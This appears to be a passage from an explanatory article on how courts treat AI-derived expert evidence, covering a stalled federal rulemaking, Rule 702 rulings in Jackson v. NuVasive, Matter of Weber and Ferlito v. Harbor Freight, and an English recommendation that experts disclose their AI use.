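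The proposal now looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Capra calculated that a revised rule published for comment in 2026 could take effect in December 2028. After the delay, the earliest date is probably December 2029. Until then, a federal judge who receives a face match from an officer has only the existing rules to apply.

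### Experts who use AI themselves

Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI, and judges have excluded testimony from experts who couldn't explain their tools. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a damages expert used two programs to score patents. He could not say how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second, but could not justify the weight he gave to factors such as the number of inventors. The judge rejected both. Understanding the second program's formula was not enough without evidence that it measured a patent's value, which is the kind of evidence a validation study can provide.

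In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The New York court tried Copilot and got a slightly different answer each time. A federal court was more lenient in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), where an engineer had finished his report on a defective tool and then used ChatGPT to confirm his view. The judge let him testify because his conclusions rested on decades of experience. But if he had told ChatGPT his conclusion before asking, its agreement would have been very weak evidence that he was right.

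In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, has recommended that expert witnesses disclose their use of AI in their reports, apart from administrative uses such as transcription. Disclosure lets the other side ask about a tool's error rate, though it doesn't prove that the tool is reliable. It is most useful if the expert must also let others repeat the query by recording the prompt and the model version, a requirement the expert in *Weber* could not have met.
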